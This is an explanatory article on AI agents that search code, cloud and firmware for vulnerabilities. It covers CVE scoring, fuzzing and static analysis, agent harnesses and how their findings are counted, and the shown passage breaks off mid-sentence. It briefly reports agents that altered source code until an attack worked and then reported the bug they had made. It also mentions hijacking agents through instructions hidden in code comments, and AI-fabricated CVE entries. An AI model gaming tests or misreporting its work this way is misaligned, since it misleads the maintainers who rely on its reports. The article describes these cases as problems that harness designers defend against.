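# AI agents that search for security vulnerabilities in open-source code, cloud environments and device firmware

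## What a vulnerability is and how people searched for them before AI agents

AI agents that search for security vulnerabilities are programs built around a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. They read software, suggest where it might be unsafe, test those suggestions and report the results. People use them on open-source code, which anyone may read; on cloud environments, the rented computers, storage and accounts on which many organisations run their services; and on firmware, the software built into devices such as routers, cameras and industrial controllers. Both people who repair software and people who break into it use these agents. Until about 2024, human specialists and simpler automatic tools did the searching, and the agents continue much of that earlier practice.

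### From a mistake to a fix

A vulnerability is a flaw in software or its configuration that lets someone do what they should not be able to do. Many bugs, such as a misspelt menu, are harmless and so are not vulnerabilities. The formal definition in the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), which govern the main public catalogue of flaws, requires a weakness that someone can exploit with "a negative impact to confidentiality, integrity, or availability". That means secrets leak, data changes without permission, or the system stops working.

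Suppose a company sells a program that opens office doors. When someone holds a badge to the reader, the program looks up the badge number in a list and releases the lock if the number is there. Each entry in the list also has an expiry date, but the programmer forgot to make the program check it. Nobody notices because the testers use their own valid badges, and the door opens as it should. A contractor whose badge expired when the job ended in March can still open the door in June.

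The missing comparison is the vulnerability. An exploit is a program or procedure that makes use of a vulnerability. Here, the exploit is simply to keep the old badge and hold it to the reader. An exploit for a web browser or an operating system is usually a carefully built piece of software or data, and a person can know about a flaw without being able to build an exploit for it.

A flaw is a zero-day as long as the company doesn't know about it, because the company has had zero days to fix it. Security specialists also use the word for an attack that relies on such a flaw. *Project Glasswing* (2026), an announcement by Anthropic, which makes Claude, uses the first sense, and *zero day attack*, a glossary entry from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), uses the second.

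An honest former contractor finds that the old badge still works and writes privately to the company. The company adds the comparison, tests the program with an expired badge, and sends its customers the corrected version, called a patch. Then it publishes a notice, and the flaw becomes a known vulnerability. It stays open in every building where nobody has installed the patch. Those buildings may be worse off than before, since anyone can now read what the mistake was.

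An unsafe setting can leave the same door open even when the program checks dates correctly. For example, an office manager who is tired of renewing badges might set them all to expire in 2099. This is a misconfiguration, a setting that leaves a correctly written system open. Under the CVE Program's rules, a vendor's unsafe default setting should generally count as a vulnerability in the product, but a well-documented change made by an authorised customer should not. The CVE catalogue therefore leaves out most of the mistakes organisations make when setting up their own systems.

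### CVE numbers and severity scores

That catalogue is the list of Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures, or CVE. The MITRE Corporation, an American non-profit, has run it since 1999, and it has grown from 321 entries to more than 300,000, according to Rijo (2026), in *CVE*. Each entry has an identifier with the letters CVE, a year and a serial number, so that vendors, customers and researchers know they are discussing the same flaw.

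Organisations authorised by the programme, many of them the vendors of the affected products, assign most of the numbers, rather than MITRE itself. The organisation closest to the product gets the first chance. If the flaw is already public and that organisation declines or fails to answer within 72 hours, a body higher up in the programme decides whether a vulnerability exists and, if so, has another organisation assign the number. The standard of proof is "reasonable evidence", and an organisation that still cannot decide after an honest effort should assign a number anyway, so that people can refer to the problem.

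A CVE number is only a weak guarantee that a flaw is real. In August 2026, *AI slop is flooding the CVE pipeline with fake flaws* (Constantin, 2026) reported an extreme case. The security firm JFrog had examined 55 CVE entries from a single online code repository and concluded that AI had invented 54 of them. The entries had still reached the US government's vulnerability database, one with the highest possible severity score.

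The score comes from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which runs from 0 to 10. In its current versions, 0.1 to 3.9 is low, 4.0 to 6.9 medium, 7.0 to 8.9 high and 9.0 to 10.0 critical. Assessors consider, among other things, how difficult the attack is and what access the attacker needs beforehand. NIST's *Vulnerability Metrics* states that CVSS "is not a measure of risk". The basic score describes the flaw and does not account for where a customer has installed the product, so the expired-badge flaw would get the same number whether the door led to a broom cupboard or a server room. A high score can also reflect a lack of information, because NIST's practice has been to assume the worst and enter 10.0 when a vendor has published no details.

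NIST used to add its own score to every entry. In April, NIST (2026) reported that submissions had risen by 263% between 2020 and 2025. Its staff processed nearly 42,000 entries in 2025, more than in any earlier year, but could not keep up. NIST now analyses priority cases first and no longer routinely adds its own score if the organisation that assigned the number has already supplied one. The only score a reader finds may therefore be the vendor's.

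Growth has since accelerated. *Cyber vulnerabilities*, a data set from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, counts 17,223 new entries in November 2026 against 3,009 in November 2025, although November 2025 had the fewest entries of any month that year. *CISA's CVE program shake-up* (O'Flaherty, 2026) cited a forecast of 96,000 entries for the whole of 2026, and the running total of Epoch AI's monthly figures passed that in November. These are counts of publications, so they don't show when anyone discovered a flaw. They also depend on reporting practices. In 2024, for example, Linux developers began assigning CVE numbers to thousands of routine bug fixes. The CVE programme nearly lost its US government funding in 2025, and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency has since proposed a framework for more accurate records.

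### Expert reading, static analysis and fuzzing

The oldest way to find a vulnerability is to have an expert read the code. An expert would probably catch the badge flaw quickly, by asking what the expiry date is for and then finding no line that uses it. Asking that question requires knowing what the program ought to do, and this knowledge is the great strength of human review. Experts also use variant analysis, in which they take a flaw that somebody has already fixed and look for the same mistake elsewhere. Google Project Zero (2024), the company's team of zero-day researchers, noted that attackers keep finding such variants and that searching for them by hand is cost-effective.

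Experts lack the time to review every function (a named block of code) in a large program. *OpenAnt* (Korda and Evron, 2026) counts 15,232 functions in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, and few people have the skill to judge them. Careful reading also misses flaws. OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for unusually strong security, contained a flaw for 27 years that let an attacker crash any machine running it just by connecting to it.

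In static analysis, a program does part of the reading. It examines code without running it and compares it with rules that describe dangerous patterns, such as text from a website visitor that passes unchecked into a database command. It can cover a whole project and repeat the check after every change, but it also raises false alarms. Korda and Evron cite studies in which the share of false warnings ranged from a few per cent to over 40%, depending on the tool and the test, and a survey in which only about a fifth of developers used such tools at all. People who receive many irrelevant warnings start to ignore them all, including the real ones. The tools also find only what somebody has written a rule for. In the badge program, the look-up and the unlocking that follows are both correct, and no general rule would say that former contractors should stay outside.

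Fuzzing takes the opposite approach and runs the program, on huge numbers of random or deliberately odd inputs, while recording what makes it crash. Many fuzzers keep any input that reaches a new part of the code and make further variations on it. The method is good at exposing memory errors, in which a program reads or writes outside the space reserved for its data, and it has a practical advantage over static analysis: each crash comes with an input that reproduces it, so there is little to argue about. (Whether an attacker could profit from the crash is a separate matter.)

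Fuzzers miss misbehaviour that doesn't cause a crash. A fuzzer could feed the door program millions of badge numbers, including expired ones, and the program would appear to be working even when it opened the door for an expired badge. A fuzzer can also run the faulty code without exposing the flaw, which may appear only for particular values. Anthropic describes a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a common video-processing library, that automated tests had missed despite running the faulty line five million times.

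### What an agent adds to a chatbot

Someone could paste the door program into a chatbot and ask whether it is safe. The model might well spot the missing comparison, but it might equally report a flaw that does not exist, or miss one because the relevant code is in another file. The exchange would end with an opinion that the user has to check.

An AI agent is a language model that plans, uses tools, reads the results and continues towards a goal. The harness is the ordinary software around the model that gives it tools, divides up the work and checks the output. An agent given the door program can open the other files, write a test with an expired badge, run it and see that the door unlocks. If the test fails to start, the agent can read the error message and try again. In Korda and Evron's system, before the model examines any functions, conventional code cuts those 15,232 OpenSSL functions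 to the 390 that outside input can reach. Later, the harness runs the model's tests in a sealed-off environment, stops each after 120 seconds and returns errors to the model for up to three rounds of correction.

The first well-documented success of this kind came from Big Sleep, an agent that Google Project Zero and Google DeepMind developed. Its target was SQLite, a database engine used in many other programs. The team gave the agent, which ran on Gemini 1.5 Pro, the text and description of a recent change to SQLite and asked it to find related problems that the change hadn't fixed. The team chose this method, called variant analysis, because a concrete starting point suits a language model better than an open-ended search.

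The agent summarised the change, named some functions where an error seemed likely and read them. It then adapted a test that the SQLite developers had written. The test failed because it needed an add-on that was missing from the agent's copy of the program. The agent worked this out from the error message, searched the code for a built-in component that could replace the add-on, and wrote a new test around it. After further attempts, SQLite crashed. The cause was a slightly different flaw from the one the agent had set out to find. A number that normally identifies a column can also take a special value with another meaning. One function did not handle that value, so it could write outside its reserved memory. The agent's account of the problem had been vague before the crash, but with the crash report it gave an accurate explanation, which Google Project Zero considered almost ready to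 send to the developers.

Fuzzing had missed this flaw, partly because one existing set-up left out the affected component and another contained an older version of the code. The team then ran a fuzzer for 150 hours of processor time and still did not find it. Even so, they called their results "highly experimental" and judged that a fuzzer built specially for the target would probably do at least as well, which is a fair reading of one successful run. The run did show that a model could form a hypothesis, test it, and recover when the test went wrong.

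### From Big Sleep to Claude Mythos Preview

The Big Sleep team reported the flaw in early October 2024, and SQLite's developers fixed it the same day, before it appeared in an official release. The team had picked SQLite because of a contest two months earlier, the semifinal of the AI Cyber Challenge run by DARPA, the US defence research agency. DARPA (2024) reported that the competing systems found 22 flaws that the organisers had planted and one real bug, which was in SQLite.

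In July 2025 Google announced that Big Sleep had found another vulnerability in SQLite, this time in versions already in use. The flaw, CVE-2025-6965, has a severity score of 7.2, which is rated high. Google said it had caught the flaw before anyone could exploit it, according to The Hacker News' *Google AI "Big Sleep" Stops Exploitation of Critical SQLite Vulnerability* (2025).

In the final of the DARPA contest in August 2025, the systems found 86% of the planted flaws, up from 37% at the semifinal, at an average cost of about $152 per task, DARPA reported. Planting flaws lets the organisers know how many there are to find, but these flaws may be easier or harder to find than those that programmers leave by accident. The systems also found 18 real flaws and supplied 11 patches for real flaws, according to *Challenge showcases AI’s power to secure America’s health care*, from ARPA-H, the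 US health research agency that was a partner in the contest.

By early 2026 general-purpose models were finding many more flaws. In February Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had found more than 500 zero-days in open-source code and that a staff member or outside researcher had validated each one, according to Axios' *Anthropic's new model is a pro at finding security flaws* (2026). According to the company's description, reproduced in Schneier's *LLMs are Getting a Lot Better and Faster at Finding and Exploiting* (2026), the model studied past fixes for similar bugs, recognised patterns that tend to cause trouble, and worked out which input would break a piece of logic, which is close to how an expert reads code. Some of the flaws were in projects that fuzzers had been testing for years. In March *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues,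 2026) reported that the same model had found 22 vulnerabilities in Mozilla's Firefox browser in two weeks. Mozilla rated 14 of them high severity.

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said the model had found thousands of serious flaws. Anthropic offered it to its launch partners and about 40 other organisations, but not to the public.

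## How agents search open-source code

The simplest way to search a project with an AI agent is to give it the source code and ask for vulnerabilities. Cloudflare, which runs network and security services for websites, started roughly this way, with one long set of instructions and a single session for each project. Cloudflare's *Build your own vulnerability harness* (2026) describes the problems with this approach. About an hour into a session, the agent reached the limit on how much text the model could hold at once and lost track of bugs it had found earlier. If a session crashed halfway through, it had to be started again. A single run also found only about half of the bugs that several runs found together, and these tended to be the simpler ones.

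Published systems therefore divide the search into stages and give each stage to a fresh agent or to ordinary code. The best documented is OpenAnt, an open-source system that Korda and Evron released in June 2026 and ran on eight well-known projects without human help. Other systems name the stages differently but run them in much the same order.

### Mapping the project and choosing where to look

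OpenAnt first uses conventional code, rather than a language model, to list every function in the project and record which functions call which others. It then attaches to each function the code it relies on, normally down to three levels. A function that looks dangerous by itself may pass its input to another that makes the input safe, so a model given only the first function would raise a false alarm.

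Next, the harness looks for entry points, places where outside data comes in, such as a web form or a routine that opens files. It follows the calls from there and drops every function that outside data cannot reach. This removes warnings about code that no remote attacker could reach and saves a great deal of money. But if the harness misses an entry point, no model will examine the code behind it. A model then examines the code around each remaining function and keeps only the functions that seem unsafe and exposed.

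Mapping can also establish what a project is for. GitHub's *How to scan for vulnerabilities* attributes many false alarms from automatic scanners to ignorance of a program's purpose. For example, if a tool is meant to run any script its user supplies, a user who sneaks in an extra command gains nothing. GitHub's agents therefore begin by writing down what each component should do, what an ordinary user may do with it and where it takes in untrusted data. Later agents check every suspected vulnerability against those notes.

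Cloudflare's harness keeps a grid of code areas and attack types, and sends more agents to the combinations that have had little attention. It also repeats any search that ends with no findings, because a suspiciously quick and empty result usually means a tool has crashed.

### Forming a suspicion and trying to refute it

A model then reads the selected code and produces candidate findings, which are suspected vulnerabilities that nobody has yet confirmed. OpenAnt's model analyzes what the code does, where its input comes from and what could go wrong as a result, using the same approach for all six programming languages in the test.

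GitHub splits the search between two agents. The first suggests the kinds of flaw a component is likely to have, and the second starts afresh and checks whether the component has any of them. GitHub's researchers expected that asking an agent to find any vulnerability anywhere would produce many invented ones. The first agent kept checking its own suggestions, so they had to tell it not to. They tell the second agent that the suggestions are unverified and that finding nothing is an acceptable answer.

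A separate step that tries to refute findings is necessary because a model's mistakes can be very convincing. Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* cites independent research in which models that caught nearly every real bug also described plausible vulnerabilities in code that developers had already fixed. Google said it built Mantis, its open-source system, because of the same problem, according to InfoQ's *Google Mantis* (2026).

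OpenAnt has the model play a remote attacker with a web browser but no administrator's password or access to the server. The model must try several routes before giving up, because early versions tried one, failed and wrongly declared the code safe. The attack must also harm somebody other than the attacker. Candidate vulnerabilities often fail these tests because other code cleans the input, the attack requires a login, or the attacker could damage only their own data.

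Cloudflare's checking agent only tries to disprove other agents' findings and cannot file its own. Before it starts, ordinary code checks that the files named in the finding exist. The agent that proposes a finding must also state who the attacker is and what security boundary the attack crosses. This rules out findings in which the attacker only does something they already have permission to do, such as changing a database.

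### Testing, removing duplicates and reporting

A candidate vulnerability that survives refutation is still unproven, so the harness tests it on a running copy of the software. The copy sits in a sealed-off environment, partly because a hijacked agent can do little damage there. Czarniak (2026) warns in *Demystifying AI Exploits* that someone can hijack an agent by hiding instructions in the comments of the code it reviews.

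A passing test can also be misleading. Cloudflare has seen agents alter the source code until an attack worked and then report the bug they had just created. Other agents wrote tests that only showed that a command designed to run programs could do so. Cloudflare's harness therefore runs every test on an untouched copy of the code and treats a finding without a working test as false. Requiring a working test probably discards some real flaws, because those that depend on exact timing, or on several services acting together, are hard to reproduce in a small test environment.

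Many of the remaining findings describe the same flaw in different words. Comparing every pair soon becomes impractical, since 10,000 findings make about 50 million pairs. At Cloudflare, ordinary code first shortlists findings that involve the same files or functions, and an agent then decides whether one fix would close several of them. The company's harness had produced 20,799 candidates by June 2026, of which about 12,057 survived the first checks. Findings from another system brought the total to 13,841. Of these, 5,442 were removed as duplicates, and 1,154 more turned out to belong to another project or to pose little risk. That left 7,245 for engineers. Cloudflare was searching its own code, so its staff could look up how each program ran in practice, but an outsider searching an open-source project usually lacks that information.

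The last stage is the report. Cloudflare produces it with a simple script and attaches the test and a proposed patch to each finding. GitHub requires file names and line numbers so that a person can quickly find and check the code.

### What OpenAnt removed and what it cost

The table shows how many functions remained after each of OpenAnt's stages, for all eight projects and for two very different ones: the encryption library OpenSSL and Flowise, a web application for building AI workflows.

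| Functions remaining | All eight projects | OpenSSL | Flowise |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the source code | 64,132 | 15,232 | 3,564 |
| Reachable from outside | 2,281 | 390 | 303 |
| Judged exposed | 586 | 49 | 160 |
| Flagged as suspicious | 376 | 28 | 129 |
| Left after refutation | 190 | 3 | 85 |
| Reproduced in a test | 144 | 1 | 64 |
| Cost of the analysis | $1,461 | $443 | $229 |

Each reproduced finding cost about $10 on average, but the cost varied widely. Findings in Flowise cost less than $4 each, while the only one in OpenSSL cost $443. Nearly three quarters of the money was spent on deciding which functions were exposed, because the model had to explore the code to find out. Korda and Evron estimate that searching every function without the initial filter would have cost about $23,700.

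Of the 46 candidates that passed refutation but not the test, only 13 clearly failed to reproduce. For most of the others, the test was inconclusive or hit an error.

Flowise and n8n, a similar program, account for 113 of the 144 reproduced findings. OpenAnt's imaginary attacker with a browser suits such web applications well but suits OpenSSL badly, because OpenSSL is a library that other programs use internally and few people would attack it through a web page. The low number for OpenSSL may therefore partly reflect the method. OpenAnt also analyzes code function by function and has no separate stage for duplicates, so one underlying mistake could count more than once. The experiment used two Claude models from 2025, and newer models might well do better with the same stages.

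### Mandiant's internal tool

OpenAnt ran unattended, whereas Mandiant, Google's security consulting and investigation business, involves people at the start and end of the process. Mandiant disclosed its Agentic Vulnerability Discovery Harness in August 2026, after using it internally for ten months. Help Net Security's *Google's AI security agents found 100+ critical software vulnerabilities* describes how the harness works.

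One agent maps the software and marks the parts to skip, and a person reviews the result before the search continues. Other agents find the entry points and gather the permission checks and input filters that apply to each, which a human reviewer would otherwise have to find across many files. Some agents then look for access control mistakes, while others trace dangerous data flows. Several more agents judge each suspected vulnerability, using settings that vary their reasoning, and a final agent combines their opinions. Throughout, the agents use rules written by Mandiant's consultants. The consultants then try to reproduce every remaining finding themselves and discard those they can't.

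The tool has covered tens of millions of lines of code and produced tens of thousands of findings. Its findings in open-source projects and widely used web extensions led to 12 CVE numbers, with about a dozen more flaws going through disclosure in August. In an investigation into stolen corporate source code, the tool found more than 100 verified, high-severity flaws in two days. Speed mattered because the thieves could search the same code. *Google Cloud unveils AI harness that finds flaws fast* (Tarre, 2026) lists code reviews and penetration tests (attacks carried out with the owner's permission) among the tool's other uses.

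Agents are unlikely to find 100 flaws every two days in open-source projects. The stolen code was private, so outsiders had probably never examined it, and Mandiant chose to publicise this case. The smaller number of CVEs is a better guide to open-source work, but it is also incomplete because many findings never receive a CVE number.

PentesterLab (2026), a company that teaches security code review, praised the tool for forming a suspicion and then trying to disprove it, but doubted whether agents should imitate human reviewers so closely. Agents can read more code and try stranger ideas than people can, and following a human procedure may waste some of that advantage.

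### How a model can notice what the developer meant

Fuzzers and static analysis miss the forgotten expiry check in the door program, but a language model can find it much as a human expert would. It has learned from enormous amounts of code and ordinary writing, so it can use names, comments and neighbouring functions as clues to what a developer intended. *An age of experimentation* (Dullien, 2026), a talk by a security researcher at OpenAI, lists asking a computer for the intent of a piece of code among the things people thought impossible four or five years earlier.

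Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) illustrates the difference with a login system that required two-factor authentication but had a hard-coded exception. Each part worked as written, and the flaw was apparent only when someone compared the exception with the purpose of the requirement. Fuzzers and static analysis tools had nothing to detect because the flaw caused no crash and sent no data to a dangerous command.

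GitHub's agents found a similar contradiction in Outline, a document-sharing program. Adding one person to a document required permission to manage its members, but adding a whole group required only permission to edit. An editor could therefore add a group that included themselves and give it administrator's rights. Outline's developers fixed the problem within three days. In Rocket.Chat, a messaging program, the code did not wait for a password check to finish and treated the unfinished check as a success, so anyone could log in to an affected system with any password. GitHub has reported more than 80 vulnerabilities found in this way.

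Agents can also find clues in a project's history. According to VentureBeat, Claude searched Ghostscript, a program that processes PDF files, after fuzzing and manual analysis had found nothing. It found an old fix that added a safety check before an operation, inferred that the same operation would need the check elsewhere, and found a place where it was missing.

In December 2026 Anthropic tested how much finding logic bugs depends on working out what the developer intended. *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (Anthropic, 2026) covers bugs in which software breaks an unwritten rule about how it should behave. Pogorelec (2026) reports the results in *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws*. The researchers gave Claude Mythos 5 the uncorrected code for 21 known bugs from SQLite and three smaller libraries. To score, the model had to supply an input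 that made the faulty and corrected versions behave differently.

Given only the code, an agent that reviewed it found 11 of the 21 bugs. Asking the model for an informal proof that the code was correct, which can expose the step where the argument fails, led to 8, and fuzzing with a model's help found none. When the model was also told which rule the code was supposed to obey, review found 20 bugs, informal proofs found all 21, and fuzzing found one. Most of the difficulty for review and informal proofs had therefore been in guessing the rule. Newer models are better at this. Without being told the rule, Claude Sonnet 4.5 found one bug and Claude Mythos 5.2 found 15. The model could submit up to 1,000 inputs in each run, so a few of the successes may be partly due to luck.

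### Why fuzzers and static tools remain useful

Anthropic chose bugs that rarely cause crashes, which puts fuzzers at a disadvantage. A comparison at Google gave a much closer result. *Fuzzers vs. AI* (Groß, 2026) compared Big Sleep, the agent that found the SQLite flaw in 2024, with Fuzzilli, a fuzzer designed for browsers' JavaScript engines. Both had been checking new code in Chrome's engine. From April to September 2026, Big Sleep filed 441 reports and Fuzzilli filed 316. After Groß removed duplicates, reports that led to no fix and bugs that were not vulnerabilities, 45 remained for Big Sleep and 37 for Fuzzilli.

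About 25% of the specific bugs appeared in both sets. This method tends to understate the overlap, presumably because developers may fix a bug that one tool reported before the other finds it. In a separate set of experiments, the overlap was roughly 60%. Each tool could still find many vulnerabilities that the other could not, and Groß recommends using both. He studied one mature project with an unusually good fuzzer, and the balance between the tools may differ in projects without one.

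Static analysis is still useful, though perhaps in a different role. Cloudflare offered its agents a static analysis tool, but in a month they never used it and instead read the code and ran it. In *The Augmented Auditor*, Tellier and Vincent (2026) use such a tool before the model starts, to pick out the paths it should read. OpenAnt's initial filter works on the same principle. A static tool gives the same answer every time and can cover a whole project, while a model with room for a million tokens (the short pieces of text that models process) can hold only about 3.5 megabytes of code.

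### Where models still fail

Even when all the code fits, a model may not take all of it into account. In Czarniak's example, a program takes in unsafe data on line 10 and cleans it on line 500. A model may miss the cleaning and report a flaw that does not exist. Splitting the program can make this worse, because the two lines may end up in different pieces.

Some intentions are not in the code. For example, a company may have a rule that regional managers must not see one another's salary data, but may not have written it down where an agent could find it. Access to internal documents helps only if they are up to date. Missing rules probably explain an apparent disagreement between GitHub, whose agents do well on access control, and Google Threat Intelligence Group, which says that models struggle with the complicated permission systems of large organisations. In Outline, both of the conflicting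 rules were in the source code.

Testing is also less reliable for such flaws. A crash normally confirms a suspected memory error. But if an agent suspects that one user can see another's records and a test fails to show this, the agent often can't tell whether the suspicion is wrong or the test is badly made. Czarniak therefore suggests reserving intensive searches for important software where test results are clear, such as programs written in C and C++.

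When an agent finds no vulnerabilities, that doesn't show the software is safe. Formal verification can guarantee that a program has a particular property by proving it mathematically, but this used to take experts years. In *Anthropic's LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale (2026)*, Claude proved security properties for 123 open-source libraries and found some long-standing bugs in the process. A proof covers only the properties someone has stated, so it is still essential to work out what the software should do.

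### Forty-five agents on fifteen projects

Most systems give each agent its own piece of code and let it work alone. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (August 2026) tested whether agents would do better together. The researchers gave 45 agents the same instruction, to find vulnerabilities in 15 open-source projects. Each agent had its own virtual computer and access to a shared forum. The agents reviewed one another's findings, and a separate agent decided which were new and valid. For comparison, the researchers assigned independent agents to particular parts of the projects' core code.

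With Claude Mythos Preview, the coordinated group found 266 vulnerabilities using 27 million tokens, while the independent agents found 21 using 6.5 million. The group therefore found nearly 13 times as many vulnerabilities with about four times as many tokens. Some of its agents built their own tools and specialised in particular kinds of flaw. A group running on Claude Opus 4.8 found 41 vulnerabilities, so the choice of model also mattered a great deal.

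Much of the group's advantage came from its freedom to search outside the core code, where it made about half of its findings. The independent agents had to stay within the core code, and there the two methods found a similar number of vulnerabilities per token. The experiment therefore supports letting agents choose where to search more strongly than it supports letting them talk to each other, though it cannot fully separate the two effects.

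Anthropic concludes that the methods complement each other because only 12 vulnerabilities appeared in both sets. However, the independent agents found only 21 vulnerabilities in total, so the group found more than half of them. The nine that the group missed, despite using far more computing power, are better evidence for running both. An AI agent made the final decision on validity, so 266 is not a count of flaws that human experts had confirmed.

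Agents that share a model tend to share its mistakes. In an early version of another Anthropic experiment, 18 of 30 agents independently chose the same name for their copy of a project. A reviewer that uses the same model as the author may accept an error for the same reason the author made it. Cloudflare tries to avoid this by using one company's model to find flaws and a different model to judge them.

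## When a reported finding counts as a real vulnerability

A company that announces how many vulnerabilities its AI agent has found may be counting suspected flaws, flaws that someone has checked, or flaws that could do serious damage. For example, Anthropic reported in May 2026 that one search of open-source code had produced 23,019 suspected vulnerabilities and 1,094 that human reviewers had confirmed as real and serious.

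### Five things a count can refer to

If an agent reports that a door-lock program doesn't check whether a badge has expired, the report is only a candidate finding. It becomes a confirmed finding when someone presents an expired badge and the lock opens.

A confirmed flaw is severe if an intruder could do a lot of damage with it, which normally means a rating of high or critical. It is exploitable if an intruder can use it in practice. Suppose the badge readers reject any badge that has been idle for a week. The program would still contain the flaw, but a contractor who left in March could not enter the building in June. A flaw matters to users only if they depend on the faulty part. A customer who collects every badge on a contractor's last day is at little risk from this flaw.

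A finding can pass some of these tests and fail others. The 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg was real, but it let an attacker write only a few bytes outside the reserved memory. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, did not consider it critical and thought it would be hard to turn into a working exploit. A minor flaw can also become important when combined with others. According to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), Cloudflare and the security company Palo Alto Networks noted that Claude Mythos Preview could link several low-severity bugs into one serious attack.

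A flaw in wolfSSL, an encryption library used by billions of devices, passed all five tests. Mythos Preview built an exploit that forged certificates, the digital documents that show a website is genuine. After wolfSSL's developers had fixed the flaw, Anthropic reported that an attacker could have used the exploit to run a fake bank website that looked legitimate.

### Precision and recall

Two measures describe how well a search performed:

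precision = real vulnerabilities reported ÷ all findings reported

recall = real vulnerabilities reported ÷ all real vulnerabilities in the code

Suppose a program contains 20 vulnerabilities, and an agent reports 10 findings, 8 of which are real. Its precision is 80% and its recall is 40%. The agent could reach 100% recall by reporting every line of the program as unsafe, but nobody could use the result. The refutation stages in systems such as OpenAnt raise precision by removing false alarms, but each real flaw they discard lowers recall.

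Reviewers can measure precision by checking the findings, or a fair sample of them. To measure recall, they would also need to know how many vulnerabilities the search missed, which nobody knows for real code. For example, experts had reviewed OpenBSD for 27 years without noticing the flaw that Mythos Preview found.

Comparing two searches gives a rough estimate of how many vulnerabilities exist, much as biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking one catch and counting the marked fish in a second. In Anthropic's experiment with 45 agents, the coordinated group found 12 of the 21 vulnerabilities that the independent agents found. If those 21 were a fair sample of all the vulnerabilities, the group's recall was about 57%, and its 266 findings came from a total of roughly 470. The true recall was probably lower, because the sample was probably not fair. Both sets of agents used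 the same model, so they were likely to miss the same difficult flaws, and the independent agents searched only the core code.

### Anthropic's figures for May 2026

Anthropic used Mythos Preview to search more than 1,000 open-source projects and published its first detailed results on 22 May. By then, six outside security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic's own staff, had assessed some of the findings the model rated as severe. The firms' job was to reproduce each problem and rate its severity again.

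| | Findings | Share of those assessed |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates of any severity | 23,019 | |
| Candidates the model rated high or critical | 6,202 | |
| Assessed by people | 1,752 | 100% |
| Real | 1,587 | 90.6% |
| Real, and high or critical | 1,094 | 62.4% |

The precision for this group was 90.6%. Another 493 findings were real but less serious than the model had estimated, and 165 were not real.

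Anthropic then applied the 62.4% rate to all 6,202 candidates that the model had rated high or critical, and said the search was on track to have found nearly 3,900 severe vulnerabilities. Reviewers had confirmed only 1,094 of these. The other 2,800 or so were a projection for 4,450 candidates that nobody had yet assessed. If those candidates turned out to be real and severe half as often as the assessed ones, the total would be about 2,500.

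The figures give little information about the 16,817 candidates that the model rated medium or low. eWeek's *Anthropic Mythos Finds 23,019 Vulnerability Candidates as Patching Lags* reports 1,726 confirmed findings across all severities at the time, and VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) gives the precision then as 90.8%. These numbers imply about 1,900 assessments, only about 150 more than the 1,752 in the table. If the two counts cover the same work, reviewers had assessed fewer than 1% of the lower-rated candidates. Multiplying 23,019 by 90.6% would therefore not give a reliable number of real vulnerabilities.

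### Whether the assessed findings represent the rest

Anthropic probably did not choose the 1,752 findings at random, so the projection of 3,900 may not be sound. In April, Carlini and colleagues wrote that they sent the highest-severity bugs to human reviewers. If the reviewers saw a larger share of the critical findings than of the high ones, the 62.4% rate is too high for the rest, because a critical finding that drops one level is still severe, while a high one that drops a level is not.

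Early evidence also suggested that the model judged severity well. In a sample of 198 reports, reviewers agreed exactly with its rating in 89% and came within one level in 98%. In the larger sample in May, however, reviewers downgraded 31% of the real findings from high or critical. The two samples may have contained different mixtures of severity, but the smaller one was clearly a poor predictor of the later results.

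Later results are more reassuring about precision. By 2 November the outside firms had reviewed 6,376 findings and confirmed 6,009, or 94.2%, according to Anthropic's (2026) disclosure dashboard. Precision rose slightly as they worked through the list, whereas it would probably have fallen if they had started with the most convincing findings. However, the new figures also cover other Claude models, and the firms still give priority to severe findings.

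The percentage also depends on what counts as real. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) uses a true positive rate, its name for precision, that includes duplicates and bugs that the maintainer is unlikely to fix, for example because the maintainer considers the kind of attack out of scope or the faulty code is hard to reach. The firms do their work before the maintainer sees the report, so Anthropic often can't remove such cases in advance.

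VulnCheck, a company that tracks which vulnerabilities attackers use, asked how the rate could rise while Anthropic was marking 1,654 findings as duplicates and withdrawing another 419. The definition explains part of this, since two reports of one real bug both count as real. VulnCheck put the duplicates at 4.4% of all 37,966 candidates in November, which understates their share because Anthropic marks duplicates in a smaller ledger of findings it has reported or plans to report. More than a fifth of that ledger's 7,349 entries were duplicates. Anthropic has since removed the duplicates from its totals for reported findings. It describes the number of patches, 629 by November, as a more reliable but slower measure of impact than the number of true positives.

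Outsiders can check little of this. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, wrote that there was "something fishy about the data" and objected that Anthropic was asking people to trust it. Anthropic withholds the details of flaws that are still open, as is usual, but publishes a cryptographic fingerprint of each finding in the ledger. When it later releases the details, anyone can recompute the fingerprint to check that the text hasn't changed. This guards against invented or rewritten findings, but it can't show that a finding is a real vulnerability or that the reviewed findings are typical.

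How easily a finding can be confirmed also depends on the kind of flaw. Most of the CVE entries on the dashboard concern memory errors, which are unusually easy to confirm. Carlini and colleagues sent Mozilla 112 bugs that Claude Opus 4.6 had found in Firefox, and all 112 were real. Precision is likely to be lower for mistaken permissions, which are harder to test.

### Real bugs that are not vulnerabilities

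Mozilla counted 22 vulnerabilities in that collaboration, so most of the 112 real bugs were not security flaws. The distinction caused more trouble at curl, a widely used program and library for transferring data over the internet. At the end of October 2026, one of curl's maintainers signed the project up for Anthropic's *OSS Scanner*, a service that sends projects findings from Anthropic's strongest models that no human has reviewed.

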